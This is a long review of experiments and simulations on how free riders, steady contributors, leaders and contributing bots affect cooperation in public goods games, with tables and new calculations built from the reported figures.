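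This mechanism fails in a fully mixed population because almost every group contains a free rider, so the most cautious players survive but never contribute. They would also contribute nothing in a single group of four with one free rider, however generous a steering agent was. A planner could make better use of their caution by arranging people into stable, overlapping groups. Unlike people in most public goods experiments, the players in this model know who is willing to cooperate before anyone contributes.

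In Zhao and colleagues' simulation described earlier, a moderate share of players with a fixed threshold encouraged self-interested learners to cooperate. In a second version, every player followed the threshold rule in some rounds and learned from experience in others. When the rule required three cooperators in a neighbourhood of five, cooperation reached about 75% as the chance of following the rule approached 33%. Cooperation fell abruptly to 25% just past that point and vanished when the chance reached about 41%. A small shift towards caution can therefore affect cooperation far more than a steering agent's extra contributions.

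Zhao and colleagues also let players change modes whenever their payoff fell. The share following the rule then settled between 50% and 60%, and with the same requirement of three cooperators, cooperation disappeared. By responding to their payoffs, the players had moved past the mix of modes that would have sustained cooperation.

### Hump-shaped contributors and a single steady giver

Hump-shaped contributors are a minority in studies of people, but they dominated some of the simulated populations in *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation*. In that model, returns rise steeply once the group's average contribution passes half the endowment, much as a hunt succeeds only if enough people join. The simulations start with a population of free riders, and successful strategies spread over 50,000 generations.

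In groups of four with steep returns, conditional cooperators came to make up about 96% of players. In groups of 8 to 13, hump-shaped contributors made up about 55% and unconditional cooperators about 24%, and together they kept free riders out. When the simulation excluded the hump-shaped strategy, free riders prevailed in groups of nine or more. In groups of 16, free riders became the most common type even when the hump-shaped strategy was available.

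In this model, a hump-shaped contributor matches the others' average, x, up to one half and gives 1 − x above that. A group made up entirely of such players never exceeds an average of one half. If an unconditional cooperator replaces one of twelve such players, the other eleven settle at 0.476 each. The group's average becomes 0.52, just past the point where returns jump. The unconditional cooperator gains more from this jump than the contribution costs, so unconditional cooperation survives. A second unconditional cooperator isn't needed to reach the jump, so it only loses money by contributing.

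An unconditional cooperator already in the group can therefore turn a steering agent's effect from positive to negative. The figures here are new calculations from the same response rule. If twelve hump-shaped contributors all start by expecting 0.3, they keep giving 0.3. An agent that replaces one of them and always gives 1 raises the other eleven players' total from 3.3 to 5.24. But if one of those eleven is already an unconditional cooperator, the agent reduces their total from 5.76 to 5.5, because the hump-shaped contributors respond by giving less. If one of the eleven is instead a free rider, the agent brings the group's average to exactly one half, which no longer exceeds the threshold.

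The coexistence requires hump-shaped contributors to keep matching at least until the group reaches the point where returns jump. If they cut back earlier, they can undermine cooperation. No one has shown that real hump-shaped contributors adjust their turning point to the returns they face.

### Do people copy what pays?

Grujić, Cuesta and Sánchez (2012), in *On the coexistence of cooperators, defectors and conditional cooperators*, tested whether players copying those with higher payoffs could explain the mixture of types in an experiment. Their conditional cooperators respond both to others' behaviour and to their own last move. For pairs of players, with parameter values close to those measured in people, they found a stable mixture of 11% near-constant cooperators, 39% near-constant free riders and 50% conditional cooperators. Other starting mixtures could lead to a population of only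 free riders.

This mixture became harder to reach as groups grew. The researchers found stable mixtures in groups of up to four but none in groups of five, and proved that none can exist in very large groups. Yet people in the experiment played with eight neighbours at once, and all three types were present. These players may not have reached a stable state, but Grujić and colleagues also question whether people copy others based on payoffs. In economic life, we usually see what others do but not how much they gain. Even when the experimenters displayed everyone's payoffs, people did not seem to base their choices on them.

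Hintze and Adami similarly acknowledge that emotions, social norms and cognitive biases affect people's decisions. Time is another obstacle, because their simulation ran for 10,000 generations, while the repeated public goods experiments described earlier last 10 to 28 rounds. Even if people learn which strategies earn more, an experiment may end long before the group's mix of strategies has changed much.

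These models are therefore most useful for identifying what behavior a steering agent makes profitable, which matters for people who care mainly about their earnings and have time to learn. They do not show whether people will follow a generous example when doing so does not raise their own earnings. Players who exactly match others' contributions would follow it, even though the agent's generosity leaves the cost of their own giving unchanged, but players who copy higher earners and never copy the agent would not.

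## Experiments on what free riders do to a group

A free rider can lower a group's contributions in two ways. Suppose a free rider replaces one of four people who would each give 10 tokens. If the other three still give 10 each, the pool falls from 40 tokens to 30, which is the arithmetic loss. If they cut back to 7 each, the pool falls by another 9, which is the behavioural loss. This second loss is the part that a steering agent might prevent, because it comes from people who respond to others.

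The two losses are hard to separate in ordinary experiments. De Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2009) point out in *One Bad Apple* that a conditional cooperator grouped with low contributors soon behaves just like a free rider. Several research teams have therefore measured how cooperative people are before assigning them to groups.

### Sorting people by how much they give

Gächter and Thöni (2005), in *Social Learning and Voluntary Cooperation Among Like-Minded People*, had students in St. Gallen play a single round in groups of three. Each student had 20 tokens, and each contributed token returned 0.6 to every member. They then ranked everyone by contribution, putting the top three in one group, the next three in another, and so on. They told everyone what their new groupmates had given, and each group played ten more rounds. Other students played ten rounds in randomly formed groups, which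 Gächter and Thöni later divided into thirds by how much they had given.

| Third | Single round | Ten rounds, sorted groups | Ten rounds, random groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 18.1 | 18.4 | 14.1 |
| Middle | 10.1 | 15.0 | 9.7 |
| Bottom | 0.8 | about 8 | about 5 |
| All groups | 9.7 | 13.9 | 9.5 |

The ten-round figures for the bottom third are estimates worked out from the other averages.

Sorting changes who plays with whom but not how many generous or selfish people there are. The arithmetic loss across all groups is therefore the same with and without sorting, so the gain of 4.4 tokens per person comes from changes in behaviour. The middle groups contributed much more than the middle third of random groups, although both started at about the same level. Gächter and Thöni suggest that many people are willing to cooperate but hold back until they have checked that their group has no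 strong free riders.

More surprisingly, the bottom groups seem to have given more than the least cooperative random groups, although the difference could be due to chance. Their contributions collapsed in the last round. Gächter and Thöni offer two explanations. These players may have realized they had nobody to exploit, so they could only earn more by cooperating with each other. Or they may have suspected that some of their groupmates were conditional cooperators with low expectations, who were worth encouraging until the end.

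The payoffs also made such strategic giving easier than in the four-player game from the first section. To break even after giving a token, a player needs the other two to give two thirds of a token more between them in response, compared with 1.5 tokens in the four-player game.

Gächter and Thöni changed both the make-up of the groups and what the members knew about it, so their experiment cannot show which change mattered. In *Disposition, history and contributions in public goods experiments*, Gunnthorsdottir, Houser and McCabe (2007) sorted people without telling them. They used each person's first contribution as a measure of how cooperative that person was, and compared groups sorted by contribution with groups reshuffled at random. The working-paper version reports that cooperative people invested significantly more in the sorted groups.

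Burlando and Guala (2005), in *Heterogeneous agents in public goods experiments*, used several tasks to classify people by type, then brought them back a week later to play a repeated game in groups of a single type. De Oliveira and colleagues report that groups of conditional cooperators gave more than groups of free riders and less than groups of unconditional cooperators. The only mixed groups were made up of leftover participants, so the experiment could not measure the effect of adding one free rider. It is also unclear whether participants knew their groupmates were the same type as them.

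Sorting does not always work. Gächter and Thöni report that Ockenfels and Weimann sorted people by their contributions over ten rounds and found no effect on cooperation. After ten rounds, a generous person who has played with free riders may already have given up on cooperating, which makes the ranking less informative. Guido, Robbett and Romaniuc (2019), in *Group formation and cooperation in social dilemmas*, surveyed 62 papers and concluded that a single round separates cooperators from free riders better than repeated play. They also found that cooperators are highly sensitive to free riders however the groups form.

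### Adding selfish players one at a time

De Oliveira and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of one free rider. On an earlier day, they used the strategy method to identify conditional cooperators and selfish people, who gave nothing or almost nothing however much others gave. They then put 102 of them in groups of three for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per round and a return of 0.5. The groups covered all four possible mixtures, and about half of the participants learned how many members of each type their group contained. The table shows the average contribution per member in the first round.

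| Group | Members knew the mixture | Members did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Three selfish | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| Two selfish, one conditional | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| One selfish, two conditional | 9.1 | 8.3 |
| Three conditional | 16.0 | 9.5 |

We can use these figures to estimate the two losses separately. If each member of a mixed group gave as much as people of their type gave in groups of only that type, the only loss would be arithmetic. For one selfish and two conditional members who did not know the mixture, the average contribution would then be 7.8. The actual average was slightly higher, so there was no behavioural loss, as we would expect when nobody had yet seen what the others gave.

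For groups that knew, the same calculation gives 12.6 tokens, but members gave 9.1. The behavioural loss would then be almost 11 tokens for the whole group, about as large as the arithmetic loss of 10. But this estimate relies on only nine people in the groups of three informed conditional cooperators, and they were unusually generous to begin with. In a separate round before they learned anything about their group, they gave 13.8 on average, while their uninformed counterparts gave 9.5. About two thirds of the later gap between them therefore already existed in that round.

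The behavioural loss is clearer over the whole game. The published version, *One bad apple* (de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel, 2014), reports that selfish players gave less themselves and also lowered what the conditional cooperators gave, with a larger effect when there were more selfish players. The 2009 draft describes the damage as gradual rather than all-or-nothing. This fits the averaging models described earlier, although groups that each collapsed at a different point could produce the same gradual average.

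The selfish players did not always free ride when the game was repeated. They gave nothing in 493 of 735 decisions and something in the other third. They gave more when they expected others to give more, and this link was about as strong as it was for conditional cooperators. A steering agent may therefore have some influence on people whose contribution tables are all zeros. However, the evidence is only a correlation, and people who have decided to give may be more inclined to expect that others will.

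### Why contributions fall without free riders

Contributions also declined in the groups with only conditional cooperators. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, explain how this can happen. They had 140 students in Zurich fill in contribution tables and play ten rounds in groups of four, with new groups every round. In each round, the students also estimated how much the others would give. Based on their tables, 55% were conditional cooperators, 23% free riders and 12% hump-shaped contributors.

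The students changed their expectations partway towards what they had just seen. On average,

new expectation = 0.415 × others' last contribution + 0.569 × old expectation + 0.118

Someone who expected 10 tokens and saw the others give 4 would next expect about 7.5. Most students also gave somewhat less than they expected from others. Together, these two habits make contributions fall. Suppose everyone expects 10 tokens and gives 8. After seeing contributions of 8, they expect 9.1. If they again give 80% of what they expect, they contribute 7.3, which lowers their expectations further.

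Fischbacher and Gächter used simulations to find out which habit caused the decline. When simulated players formed expectations as the students did but gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed close to their starting level of 8. When the players instead followed the students' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the experiment. Changing expectations alone therefore cannot explain the decline. It starts because people give less than they expect others to give, and changing expectations then carry it from one round to the next.

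In another simulation, every player followed the same average table, and contributions still fell at nearly the same speed until the last few rounds. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that free riders "just speed up the decline". This simulation is a weaker test than it seems, because the average table appears to include the free riders' zeros and so spreads their selfishness over all players instead of removing it.

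However, the conclusion still holds after a rough correction. In the average table, people give 0.956 tokens plus 0.425 for each token that the others give. If all players followed this table and expected the others to repeat their last contribution, contributions would settle at about 1.7 tokens. Without the 23% who always wrote zero, the average becomes 1.24 tokens plus 0.55 for each token that the others give, and contributions would settle at about 2.8, still far below 8.

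De Oliveira and colleagues propose instead that the decline occurs because people react more strongly when others give less than expected than when they give more. Their estimates hardly support this. People cut their next contribution by 0.067 tokens for each token by which the others fell short of expectations, and raised it by 0.054 for each token above expectations. Given the uncertainty in both numbers, the difference could easily be chance.

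The decline isn't inevitable either. Gächter and Thöni's top groups kept giving about 18 of 20 tokens, and at least half of their members gave all 20 even in the final round. These players had been exceptionally generous in the ranking round, whereas de Oliveira and colleagues accepted anyone whose contributions rose with those of others.

### How long an early push lasts

Fischbacher and Gächter's estimates also suggest how long the effect of a short burst of generosity would last. In a new calculation based on them, a steering agent in a group of four gives heavily for a few rounds and then behaves like an ordinary conditional cooperator. The table shows how much of its effect on the others' expectations remains five rounds later, assuming that people in fixed groups form expectations as these students did.

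| Free riders in the group | Others match exactly | Others give 0.77 more per token expected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 55% |
| One | 43% | 29% |
| Two | 18% | 14% |

The 0.77 figure is the average response in the experiment, including free riders. Conditional cooperators alone probably respond more strongly, so their true values should lie between those in the two columns.

One free rider roughly halves what remains of the push. But more remains than in the earlier calculation, where exact matchers copied the last round and only 13% was left after five rounds with one free rider, because people who also rely on their old expectations are slower to stop cooperating.

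They are also slower to respond. An extra token from the agent raises each groupmate's expectation by only 0.14 tokens, so an exact matcher gives 0.14 tokens more in the next round, instead of the third of a token calculated earlier. A single generous round would achieve little. With imperfect matching or a free rider in the group, the agent would have to keep giving generously, or do so every few rounds, to keep contributions up.

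### When the same average comes from unequal contributions

The calculations so far assume that people respond only to the average contribution. Van den Berg, Molleman and colleagues (2015), in *Human cooperation in groups*, tested whether people also care how equal the contributions are. They asked 240 people in Groningen, mostly students, how much they would contribute in response to each of ten combinations of contributions by three groupmates, each of whom gave 0, 10 or 20 tokens. Three pairs of combinations had the same average but a different spread, such as 10, 10 and 10 compared with 0, 10 and 20. One person's choice in each group counted for real money.

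Most people responded to the spread of the others' contributions, but in different ways. The researchers excluded 22 people who gave the same amount whatever the others did. Of the rest, 40% gave less when contributions were more unequal, 25% gave more, 20% gave more in some cases and less in others, and 15% did not respond to the spread. Those who gave more when contributions were unequal had also contributed 72% more in ten ordinary rounds than those who gave less.

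The next table rearranges the average answers to show the effect of a steering agent. It lists how much the fourth player gives in response to the contributions of the agent and two other players.

| The other two give | Agent gives 0 | Agent gives 10 | Agent gives 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 9.4 |
| 20 and 0 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 8.3 |

The bottom row shows a group with one unconditional cooperator and one free rider. The fourth player gives less in this group than in the group with two moderate contributors, although the average is the same. Raising the agent's contribution from 0 to 20 also has slightly less effect, adding 4.6 tokens to the fourth player's contribution instead of 5.1. In both groups, the agent's first 10 tokens raise the fourth player's contribution by more than 3 tokens and the next 10 by less than 2, so the increase per token is smaller when the agent gives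 everything than when it gives a moderate amount.

An agent can partly make up for a free rider by giving more. If the agent and both of the others give 10 tokens each, the fourth player gives 7.7. If one of the others gives nothing, the fourth player gives only 4.3. If the agent then doubles its own contribution to 20, the fourth player gives 6.9, which recovers about three quarters of the drop. But the added inequality also divides people. When the average contribution was 10, the share who gave nothing rose from 15% with equal contributions to 30% with unequal ones, and the share who gave everything rose from 2% to 7%.

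These answers come from a single-round decision and do not show how people would respond over many rounds. The spread also cannot affect players who see only the group's total, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment.

### Telling a group who is in it

A steering agent that knows its group's composition could share it with the other members. Gächter (2007) argues that conditional cooperators should be able to sustain high contributions if they know the others are cooperators too. Learning that the group includes a free rider, however, might discourage them.

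In mixed groups, the information seems to make little difference. Gächter and Thöni told members of some randomly formed groups what each of them had given in the ranking round. These groups contributed about as much as random groups without this information. In de Oliveira and colleagues' mixed groups, members who knew the composition gave slightly more in the first round than those who did not, but this could be chance. The draft reports that information raised contributions overall, mainly by making people respond more strongly to what they expected, but in the published version the results did not depend on information.

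In groups made up only of selfish people, knowing each other's type may help if members also say how much they expect each other to give. Nagatsu, Larsen and colleagues (2018), in *Making good cider out of bad apples*, had people play in pairs of the same type, with 20 points a round and a return of 0.75. Some pairs knew each other's type and others did not. After ten rounds, the experimenters formed new pairs for another ten and had players tell their partners before every round how much they expected them to give.

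In the first ten rounds, selfish pairs who knew each other's type gave slightly less than those who didn't, though the difference was not statistically significant. Once they exchanged expectations, they gave much more, eventually at least as much as pairs of conditional cooperators. Exchanging expectations had no such effect on selfish pairs who did not know each other's type. Nagatsu and colleagues suggest that selfish players cooperate when they realize that there is nobody to exploit and that the other player realizes this too. Their contributions dropped to zero in the last round, which suggests that they were giving for their own benefit.

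This result comes from nine selfish pairs. Two players with a return of 0.75 also profit from cooperation more easily, because a player who gives a token needs only a third of a token from the partner in response to break even. In a mixed group of four, a selfish player would still have conditional cooperators to exploit, so telling everyone the players' types would not have the same effect.

A steering agent could also mistake a newcomer for a free rider. Otten and colleagues analysed about 1.5 million contributions in an online game in which players on the same island share a sawmill. Players gave about 14% of their available resources when they had just joined a group and 32% once they were established members. After ten two-week periods in a group, they gave about 40%. If the agent announced that a new member was a free rider, it might discourage others from giving to someone who would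 have started contributing within a few months.

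## Experiments on steady contributors and leaders

If one free rider makes conditional cooperators give less, one person who always gives might make them give more. Such a person steers the group by example, whether or not they mean to. Researchers have looked for such people in data from earlier experiments and have planted them in new ones. Planting them gives much better evidence of their influence.

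### People who gave in every round

Weber and Murnighan (2008), in *Suckers or Saviors?*, searched the data of two earlier experiments for consistent contributors, people who contribute in every round. In one experiment, groups of four played six rounds, and members gave either everything or nothing. Nine of the 35 groups had at least one consistent contributor. The other members of those groups gave in 1.96 of the last four rounds on average, compared with 1.34 in the remaining groups.

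In the other experiment, 27 groups played ten rounds over a month, and members could give any part of their money. In groups with a consistent contributor, the others gave 30% of their money in the last six rounds, compared with 13% in groups without one. They gave more in total only where each contributed token returned 0.75 to every member. Where it returned 0.30, they gave more often but not more in total.

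These comparisons cannot show who influenced whom. A conditional cooperator in a generous group has no reason to stop giving, and so counts as a consistent contributor by this definition. The group's generosity may therefore have produced the consistent contributor, rather than the contributor making the group generous. The payoffs clearly mattered too, because 32.5% of players gave in every round with the high return and only 8.8% with the low one. In the month-long experiment, even someone who gave a single token each time would count as a consistent contributor.

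McAuliffe and colleagues cite this work as demonstrating that consistent contributors lead others to give larger amounts. That finding comes from the month-long experiment, in which the experimenters did not plant any consistent contributors.

### Planted contributors

Weber and Murnighan then ran two experiments in which a confederate contributed in all 20 rounds. Each member of a four-person group received 60 units a round and contributed either all of them or none, and each contribution returned 40 units to every member. Members could see what each of the others had chosen but did not know who the others were.

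In the first of these experiments, the other members gave in 9.5 of the last 16 rounds, compared with 6.95 in control groups without a confederate. In the second, members also received a description of each player's occupation. The others gave in 12.3 rounds when the steady giver was described as a PhD student and 9.7 when she was described as a part-time secretary, compared with 4.0 in the control groups. None of the secretary's groupmates ranked her as the most influential member.

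The analysis, however, left out control groups in which a consistent contributor had emerged naturally. The first experiment excluded one control group because a member had contributed in each of the first 18 rounds. In the second, five of the nine control groups had consistent contributors, and the figure of 4.0 comes from the other four. Groups with a confederate stayed in the analysis however generous their other members were. Excluding only control groups makes them look less cooperative than randomly formed groups were.

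The next table puts the missing groups back. The last three rows are new calculations from the published averages.

| | Anonymous groups | Groups told occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which others gave, with a confederate | 9.5 | 11.1 |
| Rounds in which members gave, control groups as analysed | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Rounds in which members gave, all control groups | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| Marginal effect of steering, control groups as analysed | 0.8 | 1.8 |
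| Marginal effect of steering, all control groups | 0.5 | 0.9 |

In the anonymous groups as analysed, the three other members together gave about 7.7 more times than three control members did, and the confederate gave about 9 more times than an ordinary member. The marginal effect was therefore about 0.8 extra contributions from the others for each extra one from the confederate. With all the control groups included, the two estimates are 0.5 and 0.9, on either side of the 0.80 that the averaging model predicted for random groups of people who give 80% of the others' average. But the experiments had only 14 and 20 groups, so differences this small could be due to chance.

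The smaller estimates also matter for Weber and Murnighan's claim that consistent contributors are not suckers. In their game, a contribution costs the giver 20 units after the return, and each extra contribution from someone else brings the giver 40. A steady giver breaks even if each contribution leads others to make 0.5 more on average. In the first section's game, the giver needs 1.5 more to break even, so an effect of 0.5 would mean a loss.

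*How Consistent Contributors Inspire Individuals to Cooperate* (2019) provides stronger evidence that steady givers have an effect. The experimenters randomly assigned 49 groups of four students to play a 15-round game either among themselves or with a fifth member, a computer program that always gave. They raised the game's threshold from two givers to three in groups with the program, so that its contributions brought the students no financial advantage. In the first round, giving was almost the same with the program (75%) as without it (73%). Over the last ten rounds, students gave in 6.63 rounds on average with the program and 4.22 without it.

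### Who follows a steady giver

Both research teams also measured whether people were prosocial or "proself", based on how they divided points between themselves and a stranger. In Weber and Murnighan's anonymous groups, prosocial people gave in an average of 9.9 of the last 16 rounds and proself people in 6.7, but the steady giver's effect on the two types did not differ significantly. In the 2019 experiment, the difference in effect was close to significant but also fell short.

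Proself people often give, so they are not necessarily free riders. The 2019 experiment also put prosocial and proself students in separate groups, so it cannot show how a steady giver affects prosocial people who have a selfish groupmate. None of these experiments varied the number of strict free riders.

Weber and Murnighan propose that steady givers influence other members by changing what they see as the group's norm. Members who had played with a confederate reported more cooperative norms in the second experiment, but the difference was not significant in the first. Members answered the questionnaire after the game, and it included items such as whether giving had felt good or smart. People who had given more for some other reason might well have agreed with those items too.

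In *More to morality than mutualism*, a commentary on existing research, Gill, Packer and Van Bavel (2013) argue that steady givers can also inspire others to make real sacrifices, so mutual benefit cannot fully explain moral behaviour. In the 2019 experiment, students who had played with the steady giver felt more moved and uplifted afterwards. Among the proself students, this feeling accounted for part of the increase in giving.

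McAuliffe and colleagues describe similar evidence from a workplace, a study by Mas and Moretti of supermarket cashiers whose speed the checkout scanners recorded. When shift changes brought in coworkers who were 10% more productive, slow cashiers worked about 4% faster. Fast cashiers did not slow down beside slow ones, whereas conditional cooperators in most public goods games follow bad examples as well as good ones.

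### How far one person's giving spreads

A steady giver in a large network might influence people they never meet, if their neighbours give more and then influence their own neighbours. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) tested this with 24 players at a time. Each player shared a public good with five neighbours. In each of ten rounds, players had 10 points to divide and saw what each neighbour gave. In some sessions, a computer secretly played four of the 24 positions and always gave either everything or nothing.

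When almost every person had exactly one computer-played neighbour, computer players that gave everything raised people's contributions and those that free rode lowered them. It made little difference whether a person's neighbours were also connected to one another. Close connections made neighbours' contributions more similar, but this could lower contributions as easily as raise them.

Suri and Watts then placed the four planted full givers in two adjacent pairs, so that some people had two of them as neighbours and others had none. People two steps away from them gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in sessions without planted players, so the full givers' influence apparently did not spread beyond their direct neighbours.

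A second step would be hard to detect. Suppose people give 80% of their neighbours' average, and a planted player gives 5 points more than the person it replaced. A direct neighbour's average rises by 1 point, so that neighbour gives 0.8 points more. Someone who has this neighbour among their five then gives only about 0.13 points more. Contributions varied considerably between sessions, so the experiment could easily have missed such a small effect.

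Fowler and Christakis reported in 2010 that generosity spread up to three steps from person to person. Their participants played six single-round games, each with new groupmates, according to *How neurons, norms, and institutions shape group cooperation* (Van Bavel, Pärnamets and colleagues, 2022). In *Direct and Indirect Influence of Altruistic Behavior in a Social Network*, Suri and Watts kept each participant's neighbours the same throughout, and they attribute their different results to such differences in method. A steering agent in a stable network should therefore not count on influencing people it has no contact with.

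### A lattice with few steady givers

People who naturally contribute steadily may also be too rare to influence a large population. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) had 169 people play on a grid, each with eight neighbours. In every round, each player either cooperated with all eight or defected against all eight. For each neighbour who cooperated, a player earned 7 cents by cooperating or 10 cents by defecting. Nobody earned anything from a neighbour who defected.

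On a fixed grid, cooperation started above 50% and fell to around 20% within about 25 rounds. The same people then played with new neighbours every round, and finally on a fixed grid again. The table groups the players by how they behaved.

| | First fixed grid | New neighbours every round | Second fixed grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always or mostly cooperated | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Responded to neighbours | 125 | 92 | 91 |
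| Always or mostly defected | 41 | 74 | 69 |

On the second grid, players had on average 3.3 steady defectors but only 0.4 steady cooperators among their eight neighbours. Cooperation again settled at around 20%. A simulation in which everyone followed the same average rule predicted a similar level, 22%, but produced far too little variation in players' earnings and cooperation rates. A simulation with several types of player matched both. The overall level of cooperation is therefore weak evidence of a group's composition, and a steering agent would have to observe individuals.

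After cooperating, the people who responded to their neighbours were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. After defecting, they were no more likely to return to cooperation when their neighbours were generous, and perhaps slightly less likely. If this is generally true, a steering agent should act before conditional cooperators stop cooperating. But the students in Horita and colleagues' study still responded to generosity after giving little themselves.

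### Resilient cooperators over twenty days

Steady cooperation had a more lasting effect when people played in pairs. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) reports that researchers still disagreed about whether cooperation declines as people gain experience of games with a known end. In such games, selfish players have a reason to defect in the last round. If they expect their partners to do so, they have a reason to defect one round earlier, and so on back to the start. This is called unravelling.

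One experiment tracked cooperation over 20 weekdays in August 2015. The 94 people who completed it played 20 ten-round games a day with randomly chosen partners. In each round, two cooperators earned 5 points each, and two defectors earned 3 each. If one player defected and the other cooperated, the defector earned 7 and the cooperator earned 1.

During the first week, players defected earlier and earlier in the game, but then this trend stopped. Thirty-six of the 94 players, or 38%, almost always cooperated until their partner defected, even though they earned less than the others. The researchers call them resilient cooperators. Most of the others cooperated at first and defected near the end. Over the whole experiment, players cooperated in more than 84% of their decisions.

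The researchers then simulated 100 players to test the effect of having fewer resilient cooperators. The other, selfish players estimated from experience how others behaved and tended to choose the strategy that would earn them the most. With no resilient cooperators, defection started earlier and earlier until it reached the first round. With 40%, most of the selfish players eventually defected from round 8, 9 or 10, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. The critical share of resilient cooperators was about 10%.

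We can derive this figure from the payoffs. Suppose every selfish player defects from the first round, and one of them considers waiting until the tenth. Against a resilient cooperator, waiting earns nine rounds of 5 and a final 7, or 52 points in all. Defecting at once earns one 7 and nine rounds of 3, or 34. Against another selfish player, waiting costs 2 points. Waiting therefore pays if the share of resilient cooperators, q, satisfies

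18q > 2(1 − q)

which means that q must be greater than 10%.

Free riders do little damage to cooperation in this calculation, because players in pairs, unlike those in a public goods game, can stop cooperating with a free rider without harming anyone else. If free riders replace selfish players, the critical share stays at 10%. They raise the risk of unravelling only if they replace resilient cooperators.

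The experiment included only one person who always defected. More than 80% of people cooperated at the start, compared with 40% to 60% in most earlier experiments. A less cooperative population might have fewer resilient cooperators.

### Leaders and selfish early givers

The selfish players in these games cooperated early because it kept their partners cooperating. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that this can be rational even when everyone knows when the game will end, as long as players think their partner is likely enough to be a conditional cooperator. Someone who gives for this reason looks like an unconditional cooperator until the last few rounds.

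The student whose group Weber and Murnighan excluded may have been giving strategically. He gave in the first 18 of 20 rounds, and his groupmates gave in almost all of the last 16. When the experimenter pointed out that his field's theories recommended defecting, he replied that his professors never discussed how one person's choices affect other people's, and that he had been curious. But strategic giving probably does not explain all of the effect that steady givers have on others. In the anonymous groups with a confederate, the other members gave 65% of the time in the last five rounds, compared with 36% in the control groups.

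*Who Makes a Good Leader?* (Gächter, Nosenzo, Renner and Sefton, 2012) studied groups in which a leader contributes before the others. Groups did best when their leader was inclined to cooperate. These leaders expected their followers to give more than other leaders did, but they also contributed more than other leaders with the same expectations.

In the first section's game, optimism matters because a leader loses 0.6 by contributing a token but gets 0.4 back for each follower who matches it.

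| Followers who match the leader | Free-riding followers | Leader's gain per token |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.2 |
| 0 | 3 | −0.6 |

A selfish leader would therefore give everything with one free rider in the group and nothing with two. If each follower has a 62% chance of matching the leader exactly and otherwise never responds, the leader gains an average of 0.14 per token given. If the matchers give only 80% as much as the leader, the gain disappears. Small differences in what selfish leaders expect from followers can therefore determine whether they set a good example. A cooperative leader may give even at a loss, which makes the most difference in groups where that loss is small.

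### When another steady giver helps

In two-person games, people often exploit a partner who cooperates unconditionally. Weber and Murnighan describe a 1965 experiment by Lave in which people at first cooperated with a partner who always cooperated, then tended to defect consistently once they realized the partner would never retaliate. The resilient cooperators in the 2015 experiment avoided this by retaliating. If they had cooperated unconditionally, a selfish partner would have earned 70 points by defecting throughout and only 52 by waiting until the last round to defect. Cooperation among the selfish players would then have unravelled no matter how many steady cooperators there were.

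In larger groups, a steady giver can influence some members while others exploit it, but a second one may add little. Suri and Watts found that people with two full givers as neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. They suggest that too much generosity tempts people to free ride. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the people with one full giver came from sessions in which nearly everyone had one, so their other neighbours were probably giving more too.

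A second giver is more useful when the first has not yet made joining worthwhile or safe for others. McAuliffe and colleagues describe chimpanzees in Uganda that rarely hunted monkeys unless one of two particular males was present. These males climbed first and drew the monkeys' attacks, which probably made it easier for the others to kill a monkey.

In the threshold game from the 2019 experiment, each of five members can give 10 tokens. If at least three do so, every member receives 12 tokens, plus 6 for each giver beyond the third. Suppose the group has one steady giver, three free riders and one member who gives only when doing so leaves them with more tokens. That member keeps the tokens, because two givers are not enough. If a steering agent who always gives replaces one of the free riders, the member becomes the third giver, because giving 10 tokens now brings 12 in return. If another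 steady giver replaces a second free rider, the project succeeds without the member, and giving 10 tokens would bring the member only 6 more. The member therefore stops giving and still receives 12 tokens.

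## Experiments with contributing bots in human groups

In the 2019 experiment, a computer program that gave every time led students to give more often. Mutzner and colleagues put a similar bot into an ordinary public goods game and found almost no effect. Their participants saw only the group's total, so they may not have noticed the bot's contributions. The experiment was also too small to detect a modest effect reliably.

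### One bot among three people

Mutzner and colleagues recruited participants online and put them in groups of three people and one bot. Each bot followed one strategy for all ten rounds, which was to give all 100 of its tokens, match the previous round's average or give nothing. The instructions described the fourth player as human in some groups and as an AI in others, and never revealed its strategy. The whole group had to stop if one person dropped out, so only 246 of the initial 310 participants completed the game. The final sample was 236.

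The researchers did not measure participants' own types or use them to form groups, so nobody knows which groups contained free riders.

Participants gave slightly more in groups with the always-giving bot and slightly less in groups with the free-riding bot, but these differences were not statistically significant. Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the two other people in each group softened the effect of the bot's extreme behaviour. They also used a regression to predict each contribution from what had happened one round earlier:

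| | Change in contribution, in tokens | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each token others gave in the last round | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.24 |
| Each token the participant gave in the last round | 0.28 | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Each further round | −0.59 | −0.92 to −0.26 |
| Matching bot instead of always-giving bot | −2.82 | −8.24 to 2.59 |
| Free-riding bot instead of always-giving bot | 1.10 | −4.54 to 6.73 |

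Participants therefore responded to others, but weakly. Their own previous contribution was a stronger guide to what they would do next.

### Does the regression measure the bot's influence?

The bot could influence participants only through the group's total and their earnings, which depend on that total. But the regression controls for what "others" gave. If "others" includes the bot, the last two rows of the table compare participants whose groupmates gave the same total. For example, one participant might be with an always-giving bot and two people who give 25 tokens each, and another with a free-riding bot and two people who give 75 each. Both see their groupmates give 150 tokens, so anyone who responds to the total should behave the same in both groups. Small coefficients in these rows would then not be evidence that the bot had no influence.

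Mutzner and colleagues do not define "others", but it seems to include the bot. One sign of this is that the regression estimates slightly higher contributions for groups with the free-riding bot than for groups with the always-giving bot, while the paper reports that the groups with the free-riding bot actually contributed slightly less. Both can be true if the regression counts the always-giving bot's tokens under "others".

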